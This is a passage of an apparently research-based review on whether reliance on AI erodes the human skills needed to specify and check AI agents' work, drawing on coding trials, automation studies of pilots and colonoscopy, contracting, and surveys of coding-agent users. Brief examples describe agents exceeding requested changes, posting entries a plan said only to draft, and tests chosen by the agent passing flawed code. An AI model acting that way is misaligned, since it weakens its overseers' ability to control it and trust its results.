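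NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that when occasional outages stopped the suggestions, workers who had been using the system still outperformed those who never had, which suggests that they had learned some of the answers. The outages were unplanned, so workers couldn't prepare for them, and they interrupted real work done over a much longer period than an hour in a laboratory. But an outage is usually short, so this is evidence that workers kept the skill while they were still using the AI most of the time. It doesn't show that they would keep the skill through a year without the AI.

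The result fits a distinction in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of AI in cancer diagnosis, between learning by doing a task and learning by seeing how somebody else does it. The support system had learned from successful conversations, so it showed beginners how the best workers handled a problem. Because the same problems kept coming back, the beginners used those answers with customers many times. An accountant who asks an agent once for a reconciliation script and then runs it every month sees far fewer examples of good work.

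Workers in other jobs didn't keep the gains they made with AI. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which AI helped consultants without a technical background do data science, but the consultants lost this ability when they no longer had the AI. In another study they cite, AI improved people's writing, such as emails and performance reviews, but not the work they later did alone. These people hadn't lost a skill and may have been exactly as good as before, but a company that mistook their assisted work for their own ability would overestimate what they could check.

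The support workers learned to recognise and give good answers to familiar questions. That could help with checking, but it involves little of the rest of specifying a task, because the customer brings the problem and the company has usually decided what counts as solving it.

### From understanding to specifying

These experiments measure comprehension, debugging, memory and problem solving, all of which probably help with checking results. To judge whether a result is right, a person has to know what it does and recognise faults. Oertel and colleagues' participants did this when they searched for errors, and they did it worse in code they hadn't written.

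How much this matters depends on what the person checks. The accountant can recognise a strange supplier's name without understanding the script, because that takes knowledge of the company. But if the script matches payments by amount alone, someone who doesn't understand this may never think to look for two unrelated payments of the same size. The search for errors also covered only written requirements, since participants had a description to compare the code with. No experiment here tests whether people notice when code breaks an unwritten requirement.

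The experiments provide much less evidence about the ability to state requirements, because the researchers had already stated them. Shen and Tamkin's participants received a description of each program, and the fraction problems left nothing to specify. Balepur and colleagues gave students a list of five criteria for the website, and 79% of the prompts to the agent simply copied from it. Nobody had to work out what they wanted, what the AI must not do, or how to tell that the job was finished.

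A person could therefore fail the Trio quiz and still write an excellent brief. Managers did slightly better with Claude Code than software engineers in Anthropic's usage records, which is weak evidence for this. But plenty of people who can find an error in someone else's code write vague instructions.

Knowing how programs go wrong probably helps people specify tasks, because they can write criteria that catch those errors. Five of Oertel and colleagues' participants said they had learned from their own programming mistakes where to look for errors later. The same experience might lead someone to specify how a program should handle an empty file. If so, the AI group in the Trio experiment, which made fewer mistakes, would also have fewer ideas about what to specify, but nobody has tested this.

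How people state a task may also affect how well they understand the result. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the nine students who turned the criteria into technical instructions, such as naming the page element that should show a message, answered 74% of the questions about their code correctly, compared with 65% for the 25 who copied the criteria. Oertel and colleagues found that the more of the task description people copied into their prompts, the longer they took to find errors in the model's code. Some people in the Trio experiment spent several minutes rereading the instructions and rewriting their questions, which Shen and Tamkin think may have helped them learn.

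This fits Nielsen's claim that people form their intent by articulating it. If so, people who need fewer words to instruct a model also lose a chance to think through what they want. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents than with the chat assistant they tested. One of Balepur and colleagues' students said the agent, which could see the project's files, allowed "fuzzier instructions".

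But these are all correlations in small groups. People who paste in the task description may also be the ones who don't look closely at the code. The six students in Balepur and colleagues' study who asked the agent for explanations had the lowest scores of all, the opposite of what we would expect from the Trio experiment. It would be easy to settle the question by randomly assigning people to either paste the task description or put it in their own words.

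The trials closest to a direct test come from requirements elicitation, the part of software engineering that involves finding out what a client needs. In *Collaborative and AI-Supported Requirements Elicitation* (2026), some groups discussed a problem and wrote a requirements document without AI. Others held their discussion on a platform where an AI tool generated the document. In another condition, a language model wrote the document from a transcript of the unaided groups' discussion. The study compared the documents, but the quality of a document written by a model is weak evidence of whether the people could have written it themselves.

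*AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2026) compares untrained interviewers who have AI support with trained interviewers who prepare and keep track of their own questions. The comparison is realistic because companies may well use AI in place of training. But it can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the training, a limitation stated in the paper. The untrained interviewers also have the AI's help throughout the comparison, so it doesn't show how well they would interview without it.

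No published trial seems to have tested how well people state requirements after losing access to AI. Researchers could do this with existing methods. They could have two groups of trained interviewers work for some months, one with AI support and one without, and then have everyone interview the same new client individually and without AI. Each person would write down the requirements, limits and acceptance criteria, and graders would compare them with what the client needed. If the researchers had given everyone the same test at the start, a fall in the AI group's scores relative to the other group's would be evidence of deskilling. Repeating the trial with beginners would test whether AI support keeps people from learning the skill in the first place.

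## What earlier automation did to human skill

The trials above are too short to show whether people lose a skill when they stop practising it. Better evidence comes from industries where machines took over skilled work long ago, and people stayed on to monitor them and step in when the machines failed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. The paper is about people who run industrial plants, with some examples from flying. Its central argument has five steps:

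1. Designers automate the parts of the job that they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest.
2. The operator now has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires skills that the operator used to maintain by running the plant every day.
4. Without that practice, the skills fade.
5. The operator usually takes over when something has gone wrong, so the job then demands more skill than normal.

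An operator who is out of practice may overcorrect, so that the plant swings back and forth around its target. It is then hard to tell whether the fault or the operator is causing the swings. Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people rarely use it. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

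In 1983, former manual operators supervised many automated plants. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. The former operators could lose these skills, and their successors might never acquire them. Classroom teaching would not be enough for the successors, because people learn how a plant behaves mainly by trying things and seeing what happens.

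Watching an automated system is also hard. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task". Designers install the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, who therefore can't check each one and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

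*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) distinguishes two jobs for the operator, handover, which means taking control when the AI fails, and error detection. Handover is a smaller problem for most people who use coding agents. If the reconciliation script breaks, the accountant can spend an afternoon on it, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. Error detection is harder. If the script puts a fraudulent invoice in the "matched" list, nothing alerts the accountant, who has little reason to expect a mistake after a year of good reconciliations.

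Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to show why organisations might do the opposite. An organisation pays for its staff to practise because skilled staff catch errors. A better automatic checker leaves fewer errors for them to catch, so practice is worth less while the checker works, and the organisation pays for less of it. This can happen even if managers foresee the loss of skill.

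In the worked example, an organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for one with the weakest checker. But the first organisation has stopped paying for routine practice. When the checkers fail, it initially catches only 21.5% of errors, while the other catches 75%. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, so they illustrate the irony but do not measure it.

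Retraining after a failure may come too late. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To have one unit of skill left after three rounds of losses, they need to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 units. An organisation that keeps just enough skill for today would fall short before the training helps.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

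Bainbridge supported her argument with scattered studies. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested part of it in a Boeing 747 simulator with 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation to see what the pilots could still do.

The 16 pilots controlled the aircraft by hand fairly well. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the system that tells pilots how to steer turned off. Yet when the group flew the arrival this way, they strayed from just one of 48 assigned courses. They missed more of their speed and altitude targets.

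Pilots did worse at navigation. Aircraft computers normally track the plane's position and move on to each new stage of the route. Without the computer, pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and a printed chart, which they had all learned to do in training but no longer practised.

| Task without the navigation computer | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune in to the radio beacon | 1 |
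| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Only one pilot made none of the navigation errors the researchers recorded. The pilots still knew how to operate the equipment. The more serious errors happened because they lost track of where they were and what had to happen next, which the computer usually worked out for them.

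The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly turning off the warnings. The pilots nearly always said something was wrong, but many did not work out what. When one altimeter gave false readings, five pilots never compared it with the others, and all five drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

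These results suggest that people who check work may also fail to follow up when something looks odd. An accountant might notice that the "timing differences" list is longer than usual and accept it anyway. Experience with similar faults may not be enough to prevent this. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar failures.

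Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they started using automation, so some may never have been much better at these tasks. They describe a 1971 experiment that did measure the change. People trained to fly on instruments, stopped flying for four months and were then tested again. They had kept most of their hand-eye skills but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, tracking their position and recognising abnormal situations. According to Gan and Gan, a 1998 review of research on skill decay by Arthur and colleagues similarly found that people lose unused cognitive skills faster than physical ones.

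In principle, pilots can practise navigation by following what the computer does. During the flights, Casner and colleagues regularly asked pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors without the computer, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. The researchers suggest that pilots who stop following the automation let their skills fade. But some pilots may be less attentive in general, which would produce the same correlation without any loss of skill.

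Physical skills also depend on practice to some extent. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach. According to Gan and Gan, recent flying practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total experience or time since flight school. Practice was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the pilots may explain part of this result. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a long career protects a skill. Some regulators seem to agree, since they require recent practice.

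Specifying a task is almost entirely cognitive, so it belongs with the skills that these pilots did worse on. But the pilots had a chart to follow, while someone who specifies a task has to decide what the instructions should be. No aviation study measures whether people lose that ability.

### Doctors and AI in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one.

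In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The appointment date then determined whether the software was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 that the same doctors did without AI in the three months after it. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

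Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Differences in patients' age and sex didn't explain the fall. But the comparison wasn't randomised. It compared colonoscopies from before and after the software changed, and other things also changed between the two periods.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that heavier workloads could have tired the doctors or left them less time for each patient. The study has no data on how long they spent looking, so it can't rule this out. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture.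 The detection rate fell most at the two centres where it had started highest, as one would expect if those starting rates had been unusually high by chance.

The results with AI add to the uncertainty. On days when the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have lost skill that the AI only partly replaced. But the rate may instead have fallen, both with and without AI, because the patients after January had fewer adenomas.

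Lack of practice seems an unlikely explanation, since these doctors still did almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, Osmani also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. Doctors who had got used to waiting for a mark on the screen could miss growths they were still able to recognise. A missed adenoma would be just as harmful to the patient, but this would be a change of habit rather than deskilling, and it might be easier to reverse.

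Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that installed AI in half its examination rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it for three years.

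| Study | Doctors | When they worked unaided | Change in unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | On days without AI, during the first months of use | 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After they stopped using AI | 28.3% to 27.2% (not significant) |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | After they stopped using AI | 31.9% to 36.3% (not significant) |
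| Okumura and colleagues | 53, excluding novices | In rooms without AI, over three years | No decline |

The Norwegian figures count polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so they aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, disappearing once doctors stop using AI. But the Japanese doctors were also still using AI in some of their work, and their unaided detection did not decline. This makes local conditions in Poland a more plausible explanation, although three years of extra experience could also have masked a decline in Japan.

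The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out deskilling either. Its experienced doctors detected no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and had no chance to become dependent on it. The trial's margin of error also allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors did benefit from AI, but they were learning throughout the trial, and some did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase.

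In their reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say it generated a hypothesis for others to test. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), a response to criticism of the Japanese study, says that studies of this question vary too much in length, participants and methods for definitive conclusions. That seems right. The Polish study shows that deskilling is worth testing for, but citing its six-point drop as an established effect of AI overstates the evidence.

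### Accountants who forgot their routine work

Skills may be more at risk when people stop doing a task altogether. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used automated, non-AI accounting software for more than a decade. When the accountants lost access to it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

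In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a case study of an accounting firm, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain how skill loss can build up. As people came to rely on the firm's software, they and the organisation became complacent. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to maintain their own knowledge and checked the software's output less carefully, which made them rely on it even more. Workers and managers can fail to notice the loss because the work still gets done.

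This is one case, and the researchers had to reconstruct much of what happened. But unlike the colonoscopy studies, it covers people who had gone years without doing the tasks themselves. It also suggests how losing a skill could affect specification. A firm that replaces its software has to say what the new system must do. If nobody remembers an exception that the old system handled, the requirements may leave it out.

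### Customers who still have to judge the work

An organisation that hires a contractor is a closer precedent for specifying tasks to AI than pilots and doctors, who mostly carry out tasks whose goals somebody else has set. The organisation no longer does the work, but it still has to say what it wants and decide whether to accept the result.

Nuclear regulators treat this as a separate skill. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the operator of a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer". The operator may hire contractors, but it has to keep enough expertise of its own to understand what it needs from them, specify the requirements, supervise the work and review the result. These duties are close to the five parts of specifying a task.

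The 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows what can happen when a customer lacks this ability. The aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had hired BAE Systems to help assess the aircraft's hazards. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left many hazards unresolved, but the ministry's project team had accepted the work as finished. He concluded that the team had failed to act as an intelligent customer.

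The accident shows why acceptance criteria are of little use if nobody applies them. A team member who asked which hazards were still open would have learned that the work wasn't finished. The accountant who receives a neat reconciliation with 40 items marked "unexplained, to follow" is in the same position. The accident doesn't show that hiring contractors had eroded anyone's skill, because it had several causes, including budget cuts and reorganisation.

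There is also statistical evidence that a customer's competence matters even when someone else does the work. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) studied contracts awarded by US federal agencies. More competent offices might have easier contracts, so the researchers used employee deaths as a source of changes in competence unrelated to the contracts. Greater competence led to shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations.

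Organisations also seem to know that some work is hard to specify. Levin and Tadelis (2010), in *Contracting for Government Services*, found that US cities were less likely to contract out services when it was hard to write and enforce a contract for them. If people treated AI the same way, they would keep the tasks they couldn't describe well. But contracting out takes time and money, which gives a city reason to think first, whereas a person can hand a task to an AI agent in one sentence.

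None of this shows that contracting work out makes customers worse at specifying it. They may even get better at writing requirements because they do it more often, but they risk doing so with less and less knowledge of the work. The first managers to hire a contractor may have done the job themselves and know what usually goes wrong, while their successors may know only the contracts. Bainbridge made this point about later generations of operators, and it also applies to people whose whole job is to specify work and accept the results.

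Contractors differ from AI agents in ways that could make the problem better or worse. A contractor may profit from a vague contract by charging for later changes, while an agent can redo the work in minutes. But a contractor can be liable for bad work and has a reputation to protect. A good one may also have served the same customer for years and know things the customer never wrote down.

### Skills that people could afford to lose

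Losing a skill to automation has often done little harm. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can put their attention elsewhere, for example into making sure they have seen the whole bowel. The letter compares this to what happened with calculators and autopilots. The change becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong.

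Programming is an even more favourable example. Programmers once wrote much of their software in assembly language, spelling out individual instructions for the processor. Compilers, which translate more readable languages into those instructions, gradually took over this work. Most programmers today could not write a large program in assembly, and few people think software is worse for it. Programmers put their effort into larger programs instead, much as enthusiasts expect AI users to put theirs into larger tasks.

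Several things made this loss safe. A programming language has rules for what each statement means, so programmers can usually predict what a program will do without reading the compiler's output. Compilers have bugs, but a small number of specialists can find and fix them for everybody. Programmers also kept practising how to say exactly what they wanted, though in a more convenient language.

Instructions in English lack the strict rules of a programming language. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote a short note, *On the Foolishness of "Natural Language Programming"*, arguing against instructing computers in people's native languages. He thought the strictness that many people found burdensome in programming languages was a privilege, because a few simple rules exclude nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He also thought mathematics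 had advanced so far partly because mathematicians stopped writing their arguments in words and began to use symbols.

Dijkstra suspected that machines that took instructions in ordinary language would be as hard to build as to use. People have now built them, and they are easy to use for many tasks. This counts against his prediction, but it doesn't settle whether people can state exactly what they want in English. A compiler would reject an accountant's request to flag "anything odd" because "odd" has no definition. An AI agent chooses a definition and carries on, and the accountant may never find out which one it chose.

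The comparison with compilers does hold for part of what agents do. Once an agent has written the reconciliation script, the script is ordinary code that will apply the same rules in February as in January, and the accountant can test it on December's accounts. The uncertain step is turning the request into the script. An acceptance test helps there because it gives at least part of the request a fixed meaning, as a programming language's rules do for code. Someone who can write and judge such tests may not be harmed much by forgetting how to write the script.

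To measure how close English has come to working like a programming language, researchers could give the same request to several agents, or to the same agent many times, and run the resulting scripts on unusual cases. If the scripts nearly always gave the same results, people could learn what a request would produce, as programmers do with a line of code. They would still have to know whether it was what they wanted, because every script could treat a legitimate second rent payment as a duplicate.

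## What people who supervise agents report

Usage records show how often people interrupt an agent or accept its code, but seldom why. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 people who used coding agents at work. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now.

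Before handing over a task, some interviewees set standing limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. Others used the default settings. Most then drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent work, but they reviewed the result.

Much of the planning was specification, and interviewees found it hard. They often didn't know in advance how much detail an agent needed. One gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. An agent might build exactly that, when the program needs a setting for how long the break lasts. Another compared writing a prompt to composing a coherent story in about 15 seconds. That comparison may reflect the time people spend on prompts as much as their ability to write them.

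Interviewees could ignore the agent while it worked partly because they gave it small tasks, which often took less than a minute. A year later, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). About half stepped in because it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. So in the summer of 2026, many people still had to correct agents that misunderstood them. The survey didn't measure how often agents did this, so it can't show whether such misunderstandings are becoming rarer.

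### Four shortcuts in review

Interviewees talked most about reviewing finished work. One read and approved every line because colleagues' decisions depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Review was repetitive because an agent that fixed one problem might change something else, so people felt they had to read everything again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that people used to cope. Each leaves out some of the work of specifying a task.

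| Shortcut | What the person skips | How it could go wrong in the reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the agent's plan and assuming the agent followed it | Checking the result, including whether the agent kept to its limits | The plan says to draft correcting entries, but the script posts them |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Checking for unwritten requirements, and fixing acceptance criteria too if the agent chose the tests | Every test passes, with the fraudulent invoice in the "matched" list |
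| Skimming the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary | Checking the result against each acceptance criterion | The summary looks tidy, but two bank lines are in none of the four lists |
| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory | Fixing acceptance criteria, and therefore most of the checking | An accountant who has never handled foreign currency accepts the agent's exchange-rate rule |

People who rely on plans may put more effort into stating what they want. One interviewee found watching every step too slow, so he wrote a series of documents, from product requirements to individual tasks, that the model could "blindly follow". Writing these documents is good practice at stating requirements but gives little practice at noticing when the agent departs from them.

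Another interviewee thought people could stop reading code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests and could guarantee that the specification captured what the product's designer wanted. That guarantee would be very hard to give. Participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues kept discovering new criteria as they looked at results, and someone who never looks at results has fewer chances to discover them.

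The fourth shortcut can persist even when people read carefully. One engineer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit". Another interviewee gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. But if the prompt leaves out the second rental unit, both agents may mistake the second rent payment for a duplicate.

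Interviews with 17 people can't show how common these shortcuts are. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% compared the output with the requirements when reviewing an agent's code, and 38% relied on automated tests. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who used AI coding tools, mostly software engineers. Of these, 73% ran the code and looked at the output, and 27% used unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. A quarter said they read every line thoroughly before running the code.

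Developers' reliance on plans and passed tests is weak evidence that overseeing agents wears down the abilities oversight requires, though Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite it as support for that argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so they don't know whether anyone used to review more carefully. A busy developer with intact skills also has good reason to skim.

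Some people reported accepting doubtful work for reasons unrelated to skill. Half of the respondents in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Latif and colleagues observed one developer accept code he had doubts about because he had already paid for the tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

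### Checking the code but not the actions

An agent can also do harm that never appears in its code, such as by deleting data or reading passwords. Wu and colleagues therefore asked about approving an agent's actions as well as reviewing its code. Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among everyone else, 67% did, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

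Quick approval is often sensible, but 21% of respondents often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without close review. People who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions quickly, perhaps because heavy users hear about more problems and face more requests. Heavy use probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because it remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

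People also seem to limit agents more out of habit than according to the task. Respondents rated how much freedom they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and security work. Differences between people accounted for 28% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for only 2%. Someone who thought carefully about each limit would presumably give an agent less freedom with security than with documentation.

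These percentages may not hold for developers in general. Wu and colleagues recruited people through LinkedIn, referrals and a paid survey site. They discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, most of them because people had finished implausibly quickly.

### Writing for a colleague and for an AI

People write very different specifications for an AI and for a person. For *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), Petridis, Liu and colleagues asked 16 professionals to choose a project that would take a few months, such as a literature review or a home renovation. Each spent 20 minutes describing it for a human colleague and 20 minutes for an AI. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and recruited people with a lot of experience with AI tools from their own institution.

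The versions for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for a colleague 175. Participants mostly gave the colleague a purpose and left the route open, but they set out the route for the AI. The researchers compare the first approach to a compass and the second to "railway tracks". All 16 participants described the AI's required outputs in detail. Half listed the sources it should use, and several set points at which it had to stop and report. One participant's instructions for the renovation directed the AI to the city's planning department, its building department and social media posts. The participant left these out for a human expert, who should already know to ask the planning department.

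Participants wrote these rules largely because they doubted an AI could infer their intent, set priorities or question a bad premise. One worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would realise the project needed something simple.

No AI received these documents, so the study shows what people thought AI models from 2025 needed. Each person wrote both versions, which may have led some to exaggerate the difference.

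Petridis and colleagues expect people to relax their rules as they come to trust AI. Some rules could be dropped without loss, such as one telling a capable model that building regulations come from the building department. But one participant told the AI to wait for her approval of the search criteria before starting a literature review. Those criteria determine what the review covers, so if she drops the rule because the AI usually chooses well, she also gives up a decision about what she wants. Both rules came from doubt about the AI, so people may drop both as they come to trust it.

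The documents were longer partly because of doubt and partly because participants saw a colleague's attention as limited and an AI's as unlimited, so they were happy to give the AI every file they had. That habit may well outlast the doubt. However, a large pile of files can hide that nobody has decided what the project is for.

A short brief works between colleagues partly because the colleague asks questions. Participants wanted an AI to ask questions too, since they often started without a clear picture of the result. One hoped it would stop and ask, "what is it you really want?" If agents do this, people could write fewer rules and still practise working out what they want. They may get less practice at writing rules and at working out what they want if agents guess well instead.

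Teams can also write their rules once and reuse them. Latif and colleagues found developers moving plans and coding conventions out of the chat and into files that agents read automatically. One team installed a shared skill on every member's computer. This saves repetition and makes the agent's work more consistent, but newcomers who didn't help work out the rules may not know which ones still matter.

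### Fear of losing the skill

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and on interviews with 53 of them. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude. They supervised the rest, and some feared losing the skills they needed to do so.

One interviewee explained how people might lose coding skills. Someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of documentation and code that doesn't help with that problem, but gradually learns how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the person skips that reading. Another interviewee worried less about being unable to code alone than about being unable to use AI safely. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude takes the coding skills that people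 may lose by relying on it. For example, Claude once proposed a solution that a security engineer called "really smart in the dangerous way", and only someone with experience would have seen the danger.

Other employees weren't worried. One agreed that their skills were fading but said, "I just don't need them anymore!" Another said that the fear of getting rusty assumes coding will go back to how it was before AI. That is a good answer to the fear of having to work without Claude, but not to the concern about supervision, because even if coding never goes back, people will need to supervise Claude for as long as it makes mistakes.

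These fears were mainly about writing and understanding code, and employees generally kept high-level design for themselves. If that continues, they will still get practice at deciding what the software should do. But many described the boundary between what they delegate and what they keep as a "moving target", and the share of the company's Claude Code sessions that involved design or planning rose from 1% to 10% in six months.

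In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026), a software engineer with over ten years' experience, describes a similar gap between knowing what to build and being able to build it. Malouf took a coding test, partly for fun, and got stuck almost at once. The problem was simple, and Malouf could have taught someone the solution, but couldn't write the code and gave up.

If Malouf is typical, people may lose the ability to write code long before they lose the ability to say what it should do. But Malouf also describes pasting colleagues' technical questions into an agent, even during meetings, which suggests that Malouf is delegating some of the thinking as well as the coding. This is one person's account, with no earlier test for comparison. Even before AI, engineers who hadn't practised for coding tests often did badly on them.

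The surveys suggest that such worries are common but far from universal. In Latif and colleagues' survey, 28% of respondents felt their skills were eroding. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% said they sometimes worked without an agent because they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

### How well people judge themselves

Self-reports are good evidence of what people worry about and why they work as they do, but much weaker evidence of skill. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* began by asking for the employee's name, and later asked what percentage of their work had involved AI 12 months earlier. People answering their employer by name, from memory, may have exaggerated how much its product helped them. Their complaints are more believable because they had little to gain from saying that Claude was making them worse at their jobs, though feeling rusty doesn't prove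 that a person has lost a skill.

Latif and colleagues also tested how well developers understood code they had built with AI. They watched 14 developers build a small application with their usual AI tools, then asked each to explain, fix or change part of it. Those who had written the important code themselves went straight to the right file, but three others couldn't find it. Two more were just as quick despite typing hardly any of the code, because their team's shared skill had made the agent use a structure they knew. Job title and experience were poor predictors of who would do well.

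One developer in the test, who had 14 years' experience, said that setting up a project's folders was the task AI suited best, but he then spent longer reorganising the folders it had made than other participants spent creating theirs by hand. The researchers didn't ask participants to predict how they would do, so the test can't show how accurate their self-assessments were overall.

Other experiments compare people's estimates with measurements. Wu and colleagues cite one in which experienced open-source developers believed that AI tools had made them faster, though they had taken 19% longer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People using AI scored about 3 points above a reference level but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. They were judging their performance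 with AI, so the result doesn't show how well they would have judged their skill without it.

Experience can correct some of these errors. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who hadn't been given AI thought it would raise their test scores by 25.5 percentage points. Students who had been given it, most of whom had used it, estimated 3.0 points. The actual effect was 3.9. Both groups also underestimated their own scores, expecting to get about 37% of the questions right when they got 51%.

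People can also be wrong about their own habits. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people used AI on simple tasks more often than the average rate people had predicted, and found no evidence that it saved them time or effort. So usage records may show that developers use an agent for more kinds of work than they say they do.

People may find it hardest to report how much of a specification was their own. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people could remember which ideas were theirs and which were an AI's. On average, they overestimated how many they had attributed correctly by 12%, and the most confident were not significantly more accurate. An accountant who accepted an agent's suggestion of a $500 threshold might later remember choosing it, and so honestly tell a researcher that people still make those decisions.

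## What skill loss would mean for scalable oversight

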